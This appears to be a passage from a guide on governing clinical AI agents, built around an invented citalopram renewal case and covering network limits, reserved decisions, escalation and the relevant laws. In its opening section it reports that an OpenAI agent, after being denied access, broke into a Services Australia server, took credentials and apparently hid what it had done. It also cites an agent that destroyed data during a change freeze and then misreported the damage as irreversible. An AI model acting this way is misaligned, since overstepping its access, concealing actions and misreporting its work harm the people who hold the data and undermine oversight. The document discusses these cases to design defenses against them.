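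The agent found a flaw that let it run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. According to OpenAI, the agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI describes these actions as an attempt to find the original figure. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reprints much of the company's statement. But Bettelheim cites the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which reported that the agent appeared to try to hide what it had done.

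OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing old training runs and had documented it internally by August 12. On September 10 it emailed a Services Australia inbox for public security tips, where staff first saw the message the next day, 84 days after the intrusion. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. In its September 28 statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the access and its own response. It again reported finding no access to individual patient records, but it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A hospital that gets such an email should therefore treat an initial report of no access as provisional.

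Nobody had tricked this agent. It was working on an ordinary research question, and when one source denied it access, it looked for another way in. Its developer hadn't authorized the intrusion and didn't discover it for about two months. If a gate blocks a clinic's agent from requesting letters, the agent could similarly look for the information in a system that the gate doesn't cover. The case is a poor guide to how often this would happen, because the model was experimental and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. But it does show that an agent's restraint can't be treated as a security control.

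The case also matters for whoever holds the data. Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI and no say in how the model was trained, but the flaw was in its own server, and a human attacker could have used it too. In Victoria, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key to a health reporting system and used it to retrieve survey statistics. Improving the agents' behavior would not fix either weakness, and someone else could still exploit them. When a parliamentary inquiry asked whether an OpenAI model could breach critical infrastructure such as water or gas facilities, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it would depend on the provider's own security controls, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

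Accounts differ on how sensitive the portal's contents were. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes them as including private information, while *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes them as non-sensitive. Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

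### Restricting outgoing connections

The most direct protection against an agent that tries to reach systems outside its task is to block its connections to them. The clinic runs the agent on a machine that blocks all outside connections by default, except to a short list of permitted destinations. The renewal agent needs the EHR, the pharmacy's service and the vendor's model. The network blocks any other connection and alerts the security staff. If the model in the Medicare case had been able to reach only a stored copy of published statistics, it would have failed to answer its question and done no harm.

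OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring. Kwon said that staff can now stop training immediately if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Monitoring helps with routes that nobody thought to block, but unlike a network restriction, it only works if someone notices the problem in time.

Even a short list of approved destinations can let an agent reach much of the web if it includes a third-party browsing or download service. OpenAI's agents also retrieved Australian health statistics through such services. An agent can also send the wrong data to an approved destination, as when it mentions methadone to the pharmacy, so the clinic still needs to check what the agent sends.

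The vendor's model is the largest gap in the list because the agent can't work without sending it patient data. A network rule can't limit what the vendor does with that data, so the clinic has to rely on the contract. *The Rise of AI Scribes*, a guide to AI documentation tools from the Canadian law firm Aird & Berlis, suggests checking whether the vendor trains models on the data or shares it with third parties, where it stores the data, and how long it keeps it. A clinic could avoid the problem by running a model on its own machines, but it would have to buy and maintain the hardware, and the model might be weaker.

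### Dividing the network

Blocking outside connections doesn't stop an agent from reaching other machines in the same building. Hospitals have many old machines that are difficult to update, such as laboratory computers and imaging devices. With network segmentation, the clinic puts the agent's software in its own part of the network and opens a single path to the gateway that holds the EHR token. The agent then can't exploit a flaw in an old laboratory server, even if it learns of one, because it can't connect to the server.

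Segmentation also protects data against intruders. If a hospital keeps its public website in a separate part of the network from its patient records, someone who takes over the website still has to get past another barrier to reach the records. Coker reports that the Australian government found no evidence of a broader compromise of Services Australia's network. It isn't clear how much segmentation contributed to that, since the agent may not have tried to go further.

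The main limit of a network rule is that it only controls which machines can connect, so a rule that lets the renewal agent reach the EHR can't stop it from opening the wrong patient's chart. Network rules also take a lot of work to set up, because staff have to find out which systems exchange data before they can block anything. A mistaken rule could cut a ward off from its test results.

US law does not yet explicitly require hospitals to segment their networks. In January 2025, HHS published a proposal to amend HIPAA's security rule that would require segmentation, encryption, multifactor authentication and annual penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break in. These requirements are still only proposed, although many web pages describe them as final. The federal government's regulatory website now gives July 2027 as the target date for the amendments (Bourque, 2026,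 *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027*).

The previous target for the rule was May 2026, and HHS has moved the rule from its "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm expects only some of the proposals to survive, probably the less controversial ones. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, and that more than 100 health systems and other provider organizations joined a letter asking it to withdraw the changes, objecting to the cost and to deadlines they considered unreasonable. A hospital that deploys agents before 2027 will have to justify segmentation with its own risk assessment, and the case for segmentation is stronger when an agent can try many routes in an hour.

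### Tools that nobody approved

A hospital can apply these defenses only to agents it knows about, and the hospital in the 2024 Ontario case did not know about the Otter transcription tool. The fullest account is a letter to the hospital from the office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

The former physician installed Otter on his personal device in September 2024 and gave it access to his personal calendar, which still held an old invitation to the hospital's online liver disease rounds. On September 23, the tool used that invitation to join the rounds and recorded them without notice. The people on the invitation received access to the transcript and summary, which included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients who were in the hospital at the time.

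The tool worked as designed, so a defense against misled agents would have made no difference. The commissioner's office found two administrative gaps. The physician had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organizer hadn't removed him from the invitation when the physician left.

The hospital couldn't fully undo the damage after the email went out. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the former physician to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he didn't reply. The commissioner's office told the hospital to make a formal request directly to Otter, as it should have done from the start.

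The hospital has since blocked Otter and similar tools through its firewall, but the block only covers people on site. It wouldn't have prevented this recording, because the account belonged to someone who no longer worked there and the tool joined through a meeting link. A policy against unapproved tools has a similar weakness, though the hospital's new policy tells staff to check the participant list and remove unknown AI tools before they discuss patients.

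The commissioner's office recommended two better-targeted measures. One was an audit to make sure that departing staff immediately lose all access, including calendar invitations. The other was a compulsory lobby for every online meeting about patients, where the host admits each participant by hand. A lobby works against any company's tool, including future ones, as long as the host reads the names before letting anyone in.

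## Deciding which decisions stay with humans

The renewal agent's permissions, gate and network limits control what it can read and where it can send data, but not whether it may renew the citalopram on its own. A reserved decision is one that an agent may prepare but only a person may make, and each clinic largely has to choose which decisions to reserve. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) lists unclear autonomy thresholds and escalation rules among the gaps in current oversight.

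### Four grounds for reserving a decision

A clinic might reserve a decision for a human because an error could badly hurt someone, the action is hard to undo, the law requires a licensed person, or the choice depends on somebody's values. Often only some of these reasons apply to a given action.

The most obvious reason to leave a decision with humans is the harm an error could cause. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* puts drug dosing, triage and end-of-life decisions in its top tier, and moves tasks up according to their clinical consequences, however sophisticated the model is. But the size of the possible harm doesn't show how likely someone is to catch the error. A tenfold overdose in an unsigned draft could kill the patient if someone signed it, but the physician can delete the draft in a second.

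Reserving whatever is hard to undo has the opposite problem. Nobody can unsend an appointment reminder, but no clinic would want a physician to approve each one. Some actions are also easy to reverse in the software and hard to reverse in the patient. An action is reversible in practice only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{undo}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where the three terms are the time until someone notices the error, the time it takes to correct it, and the time until the patient comes to harm. Suppose the agent wrongly refused the citalopram on Friday. Anyone at the clinic could reverse the refusal with a click, but if nobody noticed until Monday, the patient's three tablets could already be gone.

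The legal ground for keeping a decision with humans can conflict with the other two. US federal law requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner before a pharmacy dispenses a prescription drug, so even the renewal of a mild skin cream stays with a human. The exception is where a state makes special arrangements, as Utah has for its pilots. No similar rule covers the order in which a clinic reads its patients' messages, although a bad order could do more harm. The law therefore sets a minimum, and a clinic can reserve more decisions for humans than the law requires.

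Values matter even when nobody has made an error. Suppose citalopram is the only antidepressant that has ever helped this patient, and she would accept some risk to her heart to stay on it. An agent might estimate that risk better than her physician does, but the estimate can't show how much risk is worth taking. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports proposals to preserve human judgment for such value-laden decisions. This decision needs both the patient and her physician, because her preference doesn't oblige the physician to prescribe. Other value judgments need no clinician. For example, the agent can ask her whether she would rather have a phone call or a portal message, and arrange it.

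### Writing a boundary that software can enforce

A policy that "clinical judgment stays with the physician" is useless to a gate, which receives a tool call and has to allow or block it. A topic such as "medication" is little better, because it covers reading a list, drafting a renewal and stopping a drug. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, therefore classify each pairing of a task with an action. A clinic can do the same by listing every action that the agent's tools make possible and assigning each to one of three groups:

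- **May do.** The gate lets the action run, and the software records it.
- **May prepare.** The agent can save a draft, but the draft has no effect until an authorized person approves it.
- **May not touch.** The agent has no tool for the action, or the gate always blocks it. Any action missing from the list belongs here.

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes a similar division for kidney care, with actions that run automatically, those that a clinician confirms and those that the agent must escalate. Identifying missing tests is in the automatic group.

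For a reserved decision, the software also has to make sure that the person approved the action that actually runs. A university lecture, UT Austin's *Authorization boundaries*, discusses an agent that destroyed months of work during a freeze on changes. The freeze existed only as words, which the model could ignore, and no person had seen the exact change before it ran. The lecture's remedy is to check the rule in code and tie each approval to a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the prepared action changes. For the citalopram, that would work as follows:

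1. The agent saves an unsigned draft, and the software computes its digest.
2. The physician reads the draft and approves it under her own login. The software stores her identity with the digest.
3. The sending tool computes the digest again. If it matches, the prescription goes to the pharmacy. If anything has changed, the draft returns to the physician.

The agent in the lecture also reported that the damage it caused could not be reversed, but restoring the data worked. The people who write the list should therefore decide which actions count as reversible, and the agent's description of an action shouldn't affect which group that action falls into.

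Rules about single actions can miss what several actions do together. The clinic's drafting tool can only copy existing prescriptions. But if the patient once took 20 mg a day and now takes 40 mg, the agent could copy both prescriptions. Each draft would look like an ordinary renewal, but together they would raise her dose to 60 mg a day. The gate should compare her total daily dose before and after the drafts, and block them if the total changes.

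### The boundary for the citalopram request

In the invented case, the clinic might draw the boundary like this:

| Decision | May do | May prepare | May not touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal at 40 mg | Read the permitted records and list what is missing | An unsigned copy of the current prescription | Signing or sending it |
| Dose change | Tell the physician about relevant facts, such as the old ECG | Nothing | Any draft that changes the total daily dose |
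| New drug | Pass on the patient's question | Nothing | Any draft for a drug she doesn't already take |
| Refusal | Report that it can't complete a draft, and why | A summary of the reasons for and against | Refusing, closing the request or letting it expire |
| Message to the patient | Confirm receipt and ask approved questions about other medicines | A reply that contains a decision or advice | Sending advice to stop, skip or change a medicine |

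The law already determines who signs the renewal, but the clinic can decide whether the agent may draft it. Letting the agent draft it is reasonable because copying an existing prescription involves little judgment. If the clinic adopts the gate's rule about recent ECGs, that rule would still apply.

Decisions to change a dose or start a new drug are different because the agent lacks the facts needed to make them. Whether 40 mg is too much for this patient depends partly on her methadone dose and latest ECG, which are in the addiction clinic's EHR, where the agent can't see them. If the agent drafted an order for 20 mg, the dose would be a guess, but the draft would look routine. *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* likewise classifies starting a medicine or adjusting its dose as high-risk functions that need a clinician.

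Refusing this patient's request would expose her to the risks of stopping citalopram abruptly, though many people would let an agent refuse because they consider it the cautious choice. Doing nothing would expose her to the same risks once her tablets ran out, so under the table's rules, the agent also can't let a request expire.

Messages need to be divided more finely than other actions, because "we have your request" and "don't take tonight's tablet" go through the same tool. A gate can't reliably tell them apart by reading the text, so the clinic can instead give the agent one tool that sends only approved wording and another that saves free text for the physician. Google's g-AMIE, a research system that interviews patients, similarly leaves individual medical advice to a physician.

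### How published schemes sort actions

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, sort tasks into four tiers by how severe and direct the harm would be if the agent were wrong. The definitions are theirs, and the examples apply them to the citalopram case:

- **R0, administrative.** Errors mainly cause problems with workflow, compliance, privacy or logistics. An example is booking an ECG appointment.
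- **R1, information for patients.** Errors may misinform the patient without directly driving a clinical decision, as in an explanation of what an ECG measures.
- **R2, clinical decision support.** Errors may influence diagnosis or treatment even when a clinician signs off. The draft renewal belongs here.
- **R3, direct or time-critical.** Errors may cause immediate harm. Sending the prescription without a signature would probably qualify.

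The survey combines these tiers with a scale of autonomy from A0 (suggestions only) to A3 (carrying out several steps without approval for each), and found no fully autonomous A3 system in use among those it reviewed. Liu and Liu use a different scale, from A0 to A4. A draft that waits for a signature, such as a prescription ready to send, is A1 in the survey but would be A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, where A1 covers only advice. When a vendor describes its product as "A2", a hospital should ask which scale the vendor is using.

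Another proposal is to sort decisions by whether the action can be undone. Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, argues that hospitals designed their access rules to control who may see what, which was enough while people held the credentials. With an agent, he writes, what matters in an incident is whether the action was reversible, whether it touched a live system of record, and how far it spread before a person saw it. He therefore considers a read-only credential for the live EHR less dangerous than one that lets an agent write. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, would limit agents according to both whether an action can be reversed and how serious its consequences are. They distinguish drafting a set of orders from placing one.

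These schemes treat billing differently. Hughes describes a company whose software reads the chart, assigns the billing codes and creates claims without anyone retyping them. For Hughes, such a claim needs tighter control because the billing system acts on it before anyone has reviewed it. The survey, however, puts hospital automation, including billing codes, in R0, its lowest tier. It also describes hospital automation as typically A2, which means that the agent acts through gates, but its table of minimum controls starts at R1 for that level of autonomy. The survey therefore gives no minimum for the common combination of R0 and A2.

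Hughes has the better argument on billing. A hospital can correct a wrong claim, but if an agent adds a code for opioid addiction, the hospital can't undo the disclosure of that diagnosis to the insurer. R0 does include privacy harm, but the lowest tier is an odd place for such a disclosure.

His rule works less well for agents that only read. Such an agent can summarize the patient's chart, leave out the methadone and lead the physician to sign a dangerous renewal. The agent has changed nothing in the EHR, so there is nothing to undo. When the model runs on a vendor's servers, every record the agent reads has already left the clinic. Sorting decisions by data sensitivity would catch that disclosure but treat the citalopram renewal as routine, since nothing in the visible part of her chart looks especially private.

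Some schemes use several factors at once. Stanford's risk tiers were aligned with its data classification and now also cover an AI system's actions, influence on decisions and external exposure. The heart failure framework varies the tier with the patient's condition. Booking a follow-up visit is usually low risk, but the risk is higher if the patient has severe symptoms or recent low blood pressure. A variable tier is more accurate than a fixed one but harder to enforce, because the gate needs current clinical facts to apply the right rule.

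### What US law reserves

California has one of the clearest rules reserving a decision for humans. SB 1120, its law on insurers' reviews, took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), AI and other software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based even partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history. A denial sent to a physician must include the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible for the decision.

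According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 1120, licensed professionals already made these decisions under existing rules. The bill made it explicit that software can't replace them.

The law reserves for humans only decisions that go against the patient, so an insurer's software may still approve care. This makes sense for insurers, whose most harmful error is usually withholding treatment. It would be a poor model for clinics, where approving the citalopram could be as dangerous as refusing it.

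Other states have followed with rules of varying strength. Arizona already required any denial of prior authorization on medical grounds to come in writing from a medical director with an active, unrestricted state license, according to the Arizona Legislature's (2025) summary of a newer law, HB 2175. Since July 2026, HB 2175 has also required a health care provider to review each claim or request independently before an insurer denies it. Insurers may not base a denial solely on a source other than that review, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Since October 2025, Maryland has required quarterly reports on whether insurers used AI in decisions against patients (AMA, *State legislative update*).

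Seven more states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) gives their effective dates:

| State | In force from |
|---|---|
| Washington | June 11, 2026 |
| Iowa | July 1, 2026 |
| Alabama | October 1, 2026 |
| Colorado, Georgia and Utah | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | January 1, 2028 |

The wording of these state laws matters more than their number. Alabama's law prevents AI from making a coverage decision alone, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). An insurer could arguably comply by adding a brief human sign-off. California's phrase "in whole or in part" leaves much less room for that.

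Federal policy is looser and may undercut the states. Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans within Medicare, may use AI to help decide prior authorizations if it accounts for the patient's individual condition, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). InsuranceNewsNet's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* reports that a December 2025 executive order seeks to preempt most state efforts to govern AI. An executive order can't repeal a state's law by itself, so insurers must still comply with state laws for now.

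Illinois reserves a whole kind of conversation. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 1, 2025, a licensed therapist may not let AI do any of four things:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate with clients therapeutically
- produce treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states

AI may still schedule appointments, process claims and prepare therapy notes. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so it is unclear how these limits would apply if a primary care clinic's agent asked a patient with depression how she has been feeling.

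Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives recommendations to health professionals can stay outside device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyzes medical images or signals doesn't qualify. The renewal agent could therefore stay outside device regulation if it read the cardiologist's written ECG report, but not if it interpreted the tracing itself. The law determines which software the FDA may regulate as a device. It doesn't reserve any decision for a person, and clinicians can use authorized devices whose workings they can't inspect.

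### What EU law reserves

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent, but if the decision is based on health data, it requires either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. An agent that refused a European patient's renewal by itself would probably need one of these two. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, human oversight has to be meaningful, so Article 22 would still apply if a physician signed everything unread.

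Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Article 14 doesn't list decisions that only a person may make, so an agent could act alone and still comply, as long as someone could intervene in time.

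These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices.

### The dispute over fixed reservations

One argument against fixed rules that reserve decisions for humans is that they cause delay. If only a physician can renew a stable patient's medicine, the patient waits whenever the physician is busy or away, and some patients run out. Insurers that approve most requests automatically would be much slower if the law required a human to decide approvals as well as denials. A fixed rule also stays in place as the software improves, until someone notices that the reason for the rule has gone and persuades a legislature to change it.

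Critics also suspect professions of protecting themselves, and Illinois gave them some evidence. The state's announcement, quoted in Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), said the law would protect patients from unqualified AI products while also "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioral health providers. People have had the same argument for decades about whether nurse practitioners may prescribe without a physician. A rule can protect both patients and jobs, so the motive behind it doesn't settle whether patients are safer.

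People who want some decisions reserved for humans point first to accountability. A patient can phone the professional named in a Californian denial, complain to a licensing board or sue. Xu, Li and colleagues write that recommending, authorizing and executing are usually kept separate, with a licensed clinician or other designated person as the decision-maker of record. If an agent did all three and a patient was harmed, the clinic would still be liable, but no individual would have had to consider the case beforehand.

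The other main argument for keeping a decision with humans is that software repeats its errors. Suppose physicians and an agent each wrongly approve one renewal in 1,000. Over 100,000 renewals, each would make about 100 errors. The physicians' errors have many causes, and one physician's blind spot affects only her own patients. The agent's errors might all have the same cause, such as methadone missing from the medication list, which would put every patient with that omission at risk. But a repeated error is easier to recognize as a pattern, and one correction fixes it everywhere. The argument is therefore strongest where errors can stay hidden for a long time, as when a drug is missing from the list.

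Neither side has much direct evidence. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, a review from November 2026, drew on 58 sources, only 12 of which evaluated agents in the strict sense. With so little evidence, a sensible default for prescriptions is to automate the preparation and reserve the final step for a human. The clinic should record the reason for each reservation and a date to review it. It can then end a reservation based on a high error rate if the rate falls, but a change in the technology is no reason to change one based on the patient's values.

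### When preparing the work decides the outcome

All of this assumes that preparing a decision is different from making it, which is not always true. Suppose sixty renewal requests arrive on Friday, the agent ranks them, and the covering physician has time for only the first forty. If the agent ranks a citalopram request forty-fifth, nobody looks at it until Monday, and the patient may run out of tablets just as if the agent had refused the request.

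Clinicians have noticed this shift. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, an interview study, a physician expected that such a system "would organize the entire workflow" behind the scenes. Published schemes differ on how closely humans should watch such systems. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a governance handbook, assigns periodic human review to an agent that sorts an inbox, while the intensive care framework puts triage in its highest tier. Both could be right, because the danger of a badly sorted inbox depends on whether staff clear it every day.

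The law is moving toward treating some work that prepares a decision as decision-making. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a clinic that followed an agent's ranking of patients without question might be letting the agent decide. The AI Act exempts some systems that only prepare for an assessment, but not if they profile people, and ranking patients by their health data could well count as profiling. California's ban on software that delays care might cover an insurer's queue of treatment requests if the software moved one back because it judged the treatment unnecessary. The statute doesn't specify whether an ordinary wait for a human reviewer counts as delay.

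A clinic can decide whether an agent may order its request queue by asking whether reversing the order would change any patient's outcome. The agent may choose the order if the physician clears every request the same day, because the order is then only a convenience. If some requests wait over a weekend, the order determines which patients wait, so a person should set it. The clinic's physicians can do this without sorting sixty messages by hand. They can set a rule, such as putting patients with the fewest tablets left first, and have ordinary software apply it.

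The agent can still flag messages that sound urgent. But moving one request up the queue delays the others, so the clinic also needs a limit on how long any request can wait, based on when the patient's tablets will run out.

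## Stopping and handing a case to a person

A limit on waiting times helps only if the agent also identifies requests that can't wait. In the invented case, suppose the patient's message about her citalopram also says, "I fainted in the shower on Wednesday." Fainting can be a sign of a dangerous heart rhythm, and under the US label for citalopram, prescribers should investigate it, including with heart monitoring. The agent still has no information about the methadone, but it has enough to escalate, which means stopping work on the case and handing it to a person with the authority to decide it.

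### One escalation from start to finish

The clinic's software could handle the message like this:

1. The model that reads incoming messages fills in a field for new symptoms. A fixed rule finds "fainting" there and marks the case as stopped.
2. The gate blocks all further tool calls for the case except those the handover needs. If the agent has already saved a draft renewal, the software withdraws it.
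3. The software sends the patient a message that the clinic's physicians wrote in advance. It tells her that a clinician will call today, and that she should call emergency services if she faints again.
4. The agent writes a handover note. The software sends it to the covering physician and starts a timer.
5. The physician accepts the case under her own login, which stops the timer.

The software withdraws the draft because the draft would look like any other in a long queue, and a physician in a hurry might sign it before reading the note. The software also blocks further searches, which is more debatable. The agent could save her time by looking for earlier fainting episodes, but that would delay the handover and open parts of the chart that aren't needed for a renewal. She can start a new search once she has the case.

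A useful note starts with the decision the physician has to make and how soon. For this patient, it would also contain:

- her own words about the fainting
- the request for citalopram 40 mg and the date her tablets run out
- the potassium result from the spring and the fourteen-month-old ECG
- what the agent couldn't check, including medicines from other clinics
- what the agent has already done, including the message to her

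Her own words matter because a paraphrase such as "reports dizziness" would make the case look less urgent. The agent should probably leave out its own theory of the cause, because it has seen only part of the record and a confident guess about dehydration could draw attention away from her heart.

The note should go to a named person who can make the decision, not to a shared inbox. On a Friday afternoon, that person is the covering physician. The pharmacist could advise her until five but can't decide on the renewal. The addiction clinic's on-call clinician has the current methadone dose and the newer ECG, but only a person can contact that clinician, because the agent doesn't know the clinic is involved.

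The clinic also has to plan for when nobody answers. It could give the physician fifteen minutes to accept the case, then have a staff member phone her, then try a second physician. If an hour passes without an answer, a nurse could phone the patient and send her to an emergency department. The right times depend on how quickly the patient could come to harm, not on how busy the clinic is.

An ordinary renewal with no warning signs can wait longer, and an emergency refill can serve as a fallback. Most US states let a pharmacist dispense one for a long-term medicine that isn't a controlled substance if nobody can reach the prescriber, according to a May 2026 policy memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises the state's AI pilots. Utah allows 30 days' supply or the quantity last dispensed. A refill would keep the patient with three tablets left from running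 out, but she has fainted, and it would give her more citalopram before anyone had considered whether her heart was involved.

Silence should never count as a decision, whatever the deadline. Utah's agreements with two large health systems require the state's written approval before a pilot moves to its next phase, but a complete request counts as approved if the state doesn't answer within 30 business days. That may be tolerable for paperwork between institutions, but prescriptions shouldn't be approved this way.

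### A rule for known cases

Fainting belongs on a list of triggers because physicians know in advance what it could mean. The Utah memo proposes similar lists for riskier drugs. Before each refill of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the AI would ask about unusual bruising, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned procedures. If the patient answered yes to any of these questions, the AI would send the request to a physician.

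For cases of a familiar type, a clinic can also calculate whether a review is worth its cost. Let $p$ be the agent's chance of an error, $q$ the reviewer's chance of an error, $L$ the loss from an error and $c$ the cost of a review. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is $pL$. If a person reviews the case, the clinic pays for the review and still bears the reviewer's errors. The agent should therefore act alone only when

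$$pL < c + qL \qquad \text{or, equivalently,} \qquad p < q + \frac{c}{L}$$

These invented figures compare a mild skin cream with citalopram:

| | Skin cream | Citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's chance of error ($p$) | 1% | 0.2% |
| Reviewer's chance of error ($q$) | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Loss from an error ($L$) | $200 | $50,000 |
| Cost of a review ($c$) | $10 | $10 |
| Expected loss if the agent acts alone | $2 | $100 |
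| Expected cost with a review | $11 | $60 |

The agent makes five times as many errors with the skin cream as with citalopram, yet only the citalopram renewals are worth reviewing. The agent's error rate on citalopram would have to be below 0.12% for it to renew the drug without review. A clinic can tolerate many unnecessary escalations when the stakes are high, because preventing one citalopram error would justify 5,000 needless reviews.

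The rule applies only to decisions that the clinic and the law allow an agent to make. It also treats $c$ and $q$ as fixed, but both grow with the number of cases. If the agent sends everything to one physician, patients wait longer and she has less time for each of them, so her error rate probably rises.

### Choices nobody anticipated

The weak point of the rule is $p$. A clinic estimates it from past cases, so it is an average and may be badly wrong for an unusual patient. Suppose the agent's error rate across all citalopram renewals is 0.1%, which is low enough for it to act alone. Suppose also that one patient in 2,000 takes a dangerous drug that isn't on her chart, and that the agent is wrong about one in five of these patients. They add only 0.01 percentage points to the average error rate, so nobody would notice them in the test results. But the expected loss for each of them is $10,000,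 compared with $50 for the average patient.

Asking the agent how confident it is doesn't solve this. In the citalopram case, it would be confident because the medication list shows no interaction.

Suppose a patient asks the clinic to send her prescription to a pharmacy near her sister's house because she has just left her husband. The phone number in her record is his. She reports no symptoms and the renewal is medically routine, so none of the agent's triggers for stopping apply. The clinic has approved the agent's confirmation texts, which name the pharmacy, so the agent sends one and tells her husband roughly where she is. The clinic has no error rate for this decision because nobody there had recognized that sending the text was a decision.

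Alternatively, the agent could stop by default and continue only when a case matches an approved type. The clinic might define a routine renewal as the same drug at the same dose for an adult with no new symptoms, a recent enough ECG and nothing else in her message. The request about the new pharmacy would fail that last condition and go to a person, even though nobody had planned for it. But so would many harmless messages that also contain something else, such as a question about parking. The check also depends on the data available, so a patient with a recent ECG could still pass while taking a drug the agent can't see.

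Software can also flag unusual cases, either by finding the requests that differ most from past ones or by running several models and looking for disagreements. This can catch things that nobody put on a list, but unusual cases are not necessarily dangerous. A long message in Portuguese might stand out at a clinic where most patients write in English, while the citalopram request without the sentence about fainting would look ordinary. Several models that read the same incomplete chart would probably agree on the same wrong answer.

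The patient can provide information that none of the software has. A clinic can let her ask for a person at any point, without giving a reason or losing her place in the queue. The woman who has left her husband might well use that option, but the citalopram patient might not, because she may not know that fainting can be related to an antidepressant.

I think the approved type should be the basis, because it is the only one of these methods that makes stopping the default. The other two are worth adding because they take little extra work and fail in different ways.

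### Tests of whether models know when to stop

Tests from 2025 suggested that models didn't reliably recognize when they should stop. In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (2025), Griot and colleagues gave twelve models multiple-choice medical questions, some of which had no correct option or couldn't be answered. The models scored well on ordinary questions but gave confident answers even when the correct option was missing.

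*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which lacked necessary information or rested on a false premise. Training models to reason at length made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer. A carefully written prompt helped but didn't solve the problem.

Current models are far stronger, so these scores are out of date. But *AbstentionBench* also found that larger models were little better at declining to answer, so greater general ability may not be enough. Both tests used questions with a known right response, while an agent at work has to notice that something is wrong.

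As with defenses against prompt injection, a fair test should count the times an agent stops needlessly as well as the times it should have stopped but didn't. Utah's pilots are more informative because they provide both kinds of figures for real patients.

### What the Utah pilots allow

The Utah office can agree with a licensing agency to waive a state rule for one company's product. An agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended at most twice, for the same length each time. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

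By mid-October 2026 the state had approved four prescribing pilots, listed in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Authorized AI Pilots*:

| Company | What its AI may do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common medicines | Live since January 2026 |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric medicines for stable patients | Approved in March, not started |
| August AI | Renew long-term medicines, at first no more than three times in a row | Approved in October, not started |
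| Nolla Health | Prescribe and refill acne creams and gels | Active since October 5 |

In all three renewal pilots, the AI may only renew a medicine that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, and it may not change the dose or renew a controlled substance. Each agreement also sets its own conditions for when the AI must stop. Legion Health's AI must stop at any sign of suicidal thinking, severe side effects, mania or pregnancy. August AI's must also stop if required laboratory monitoring is missing.

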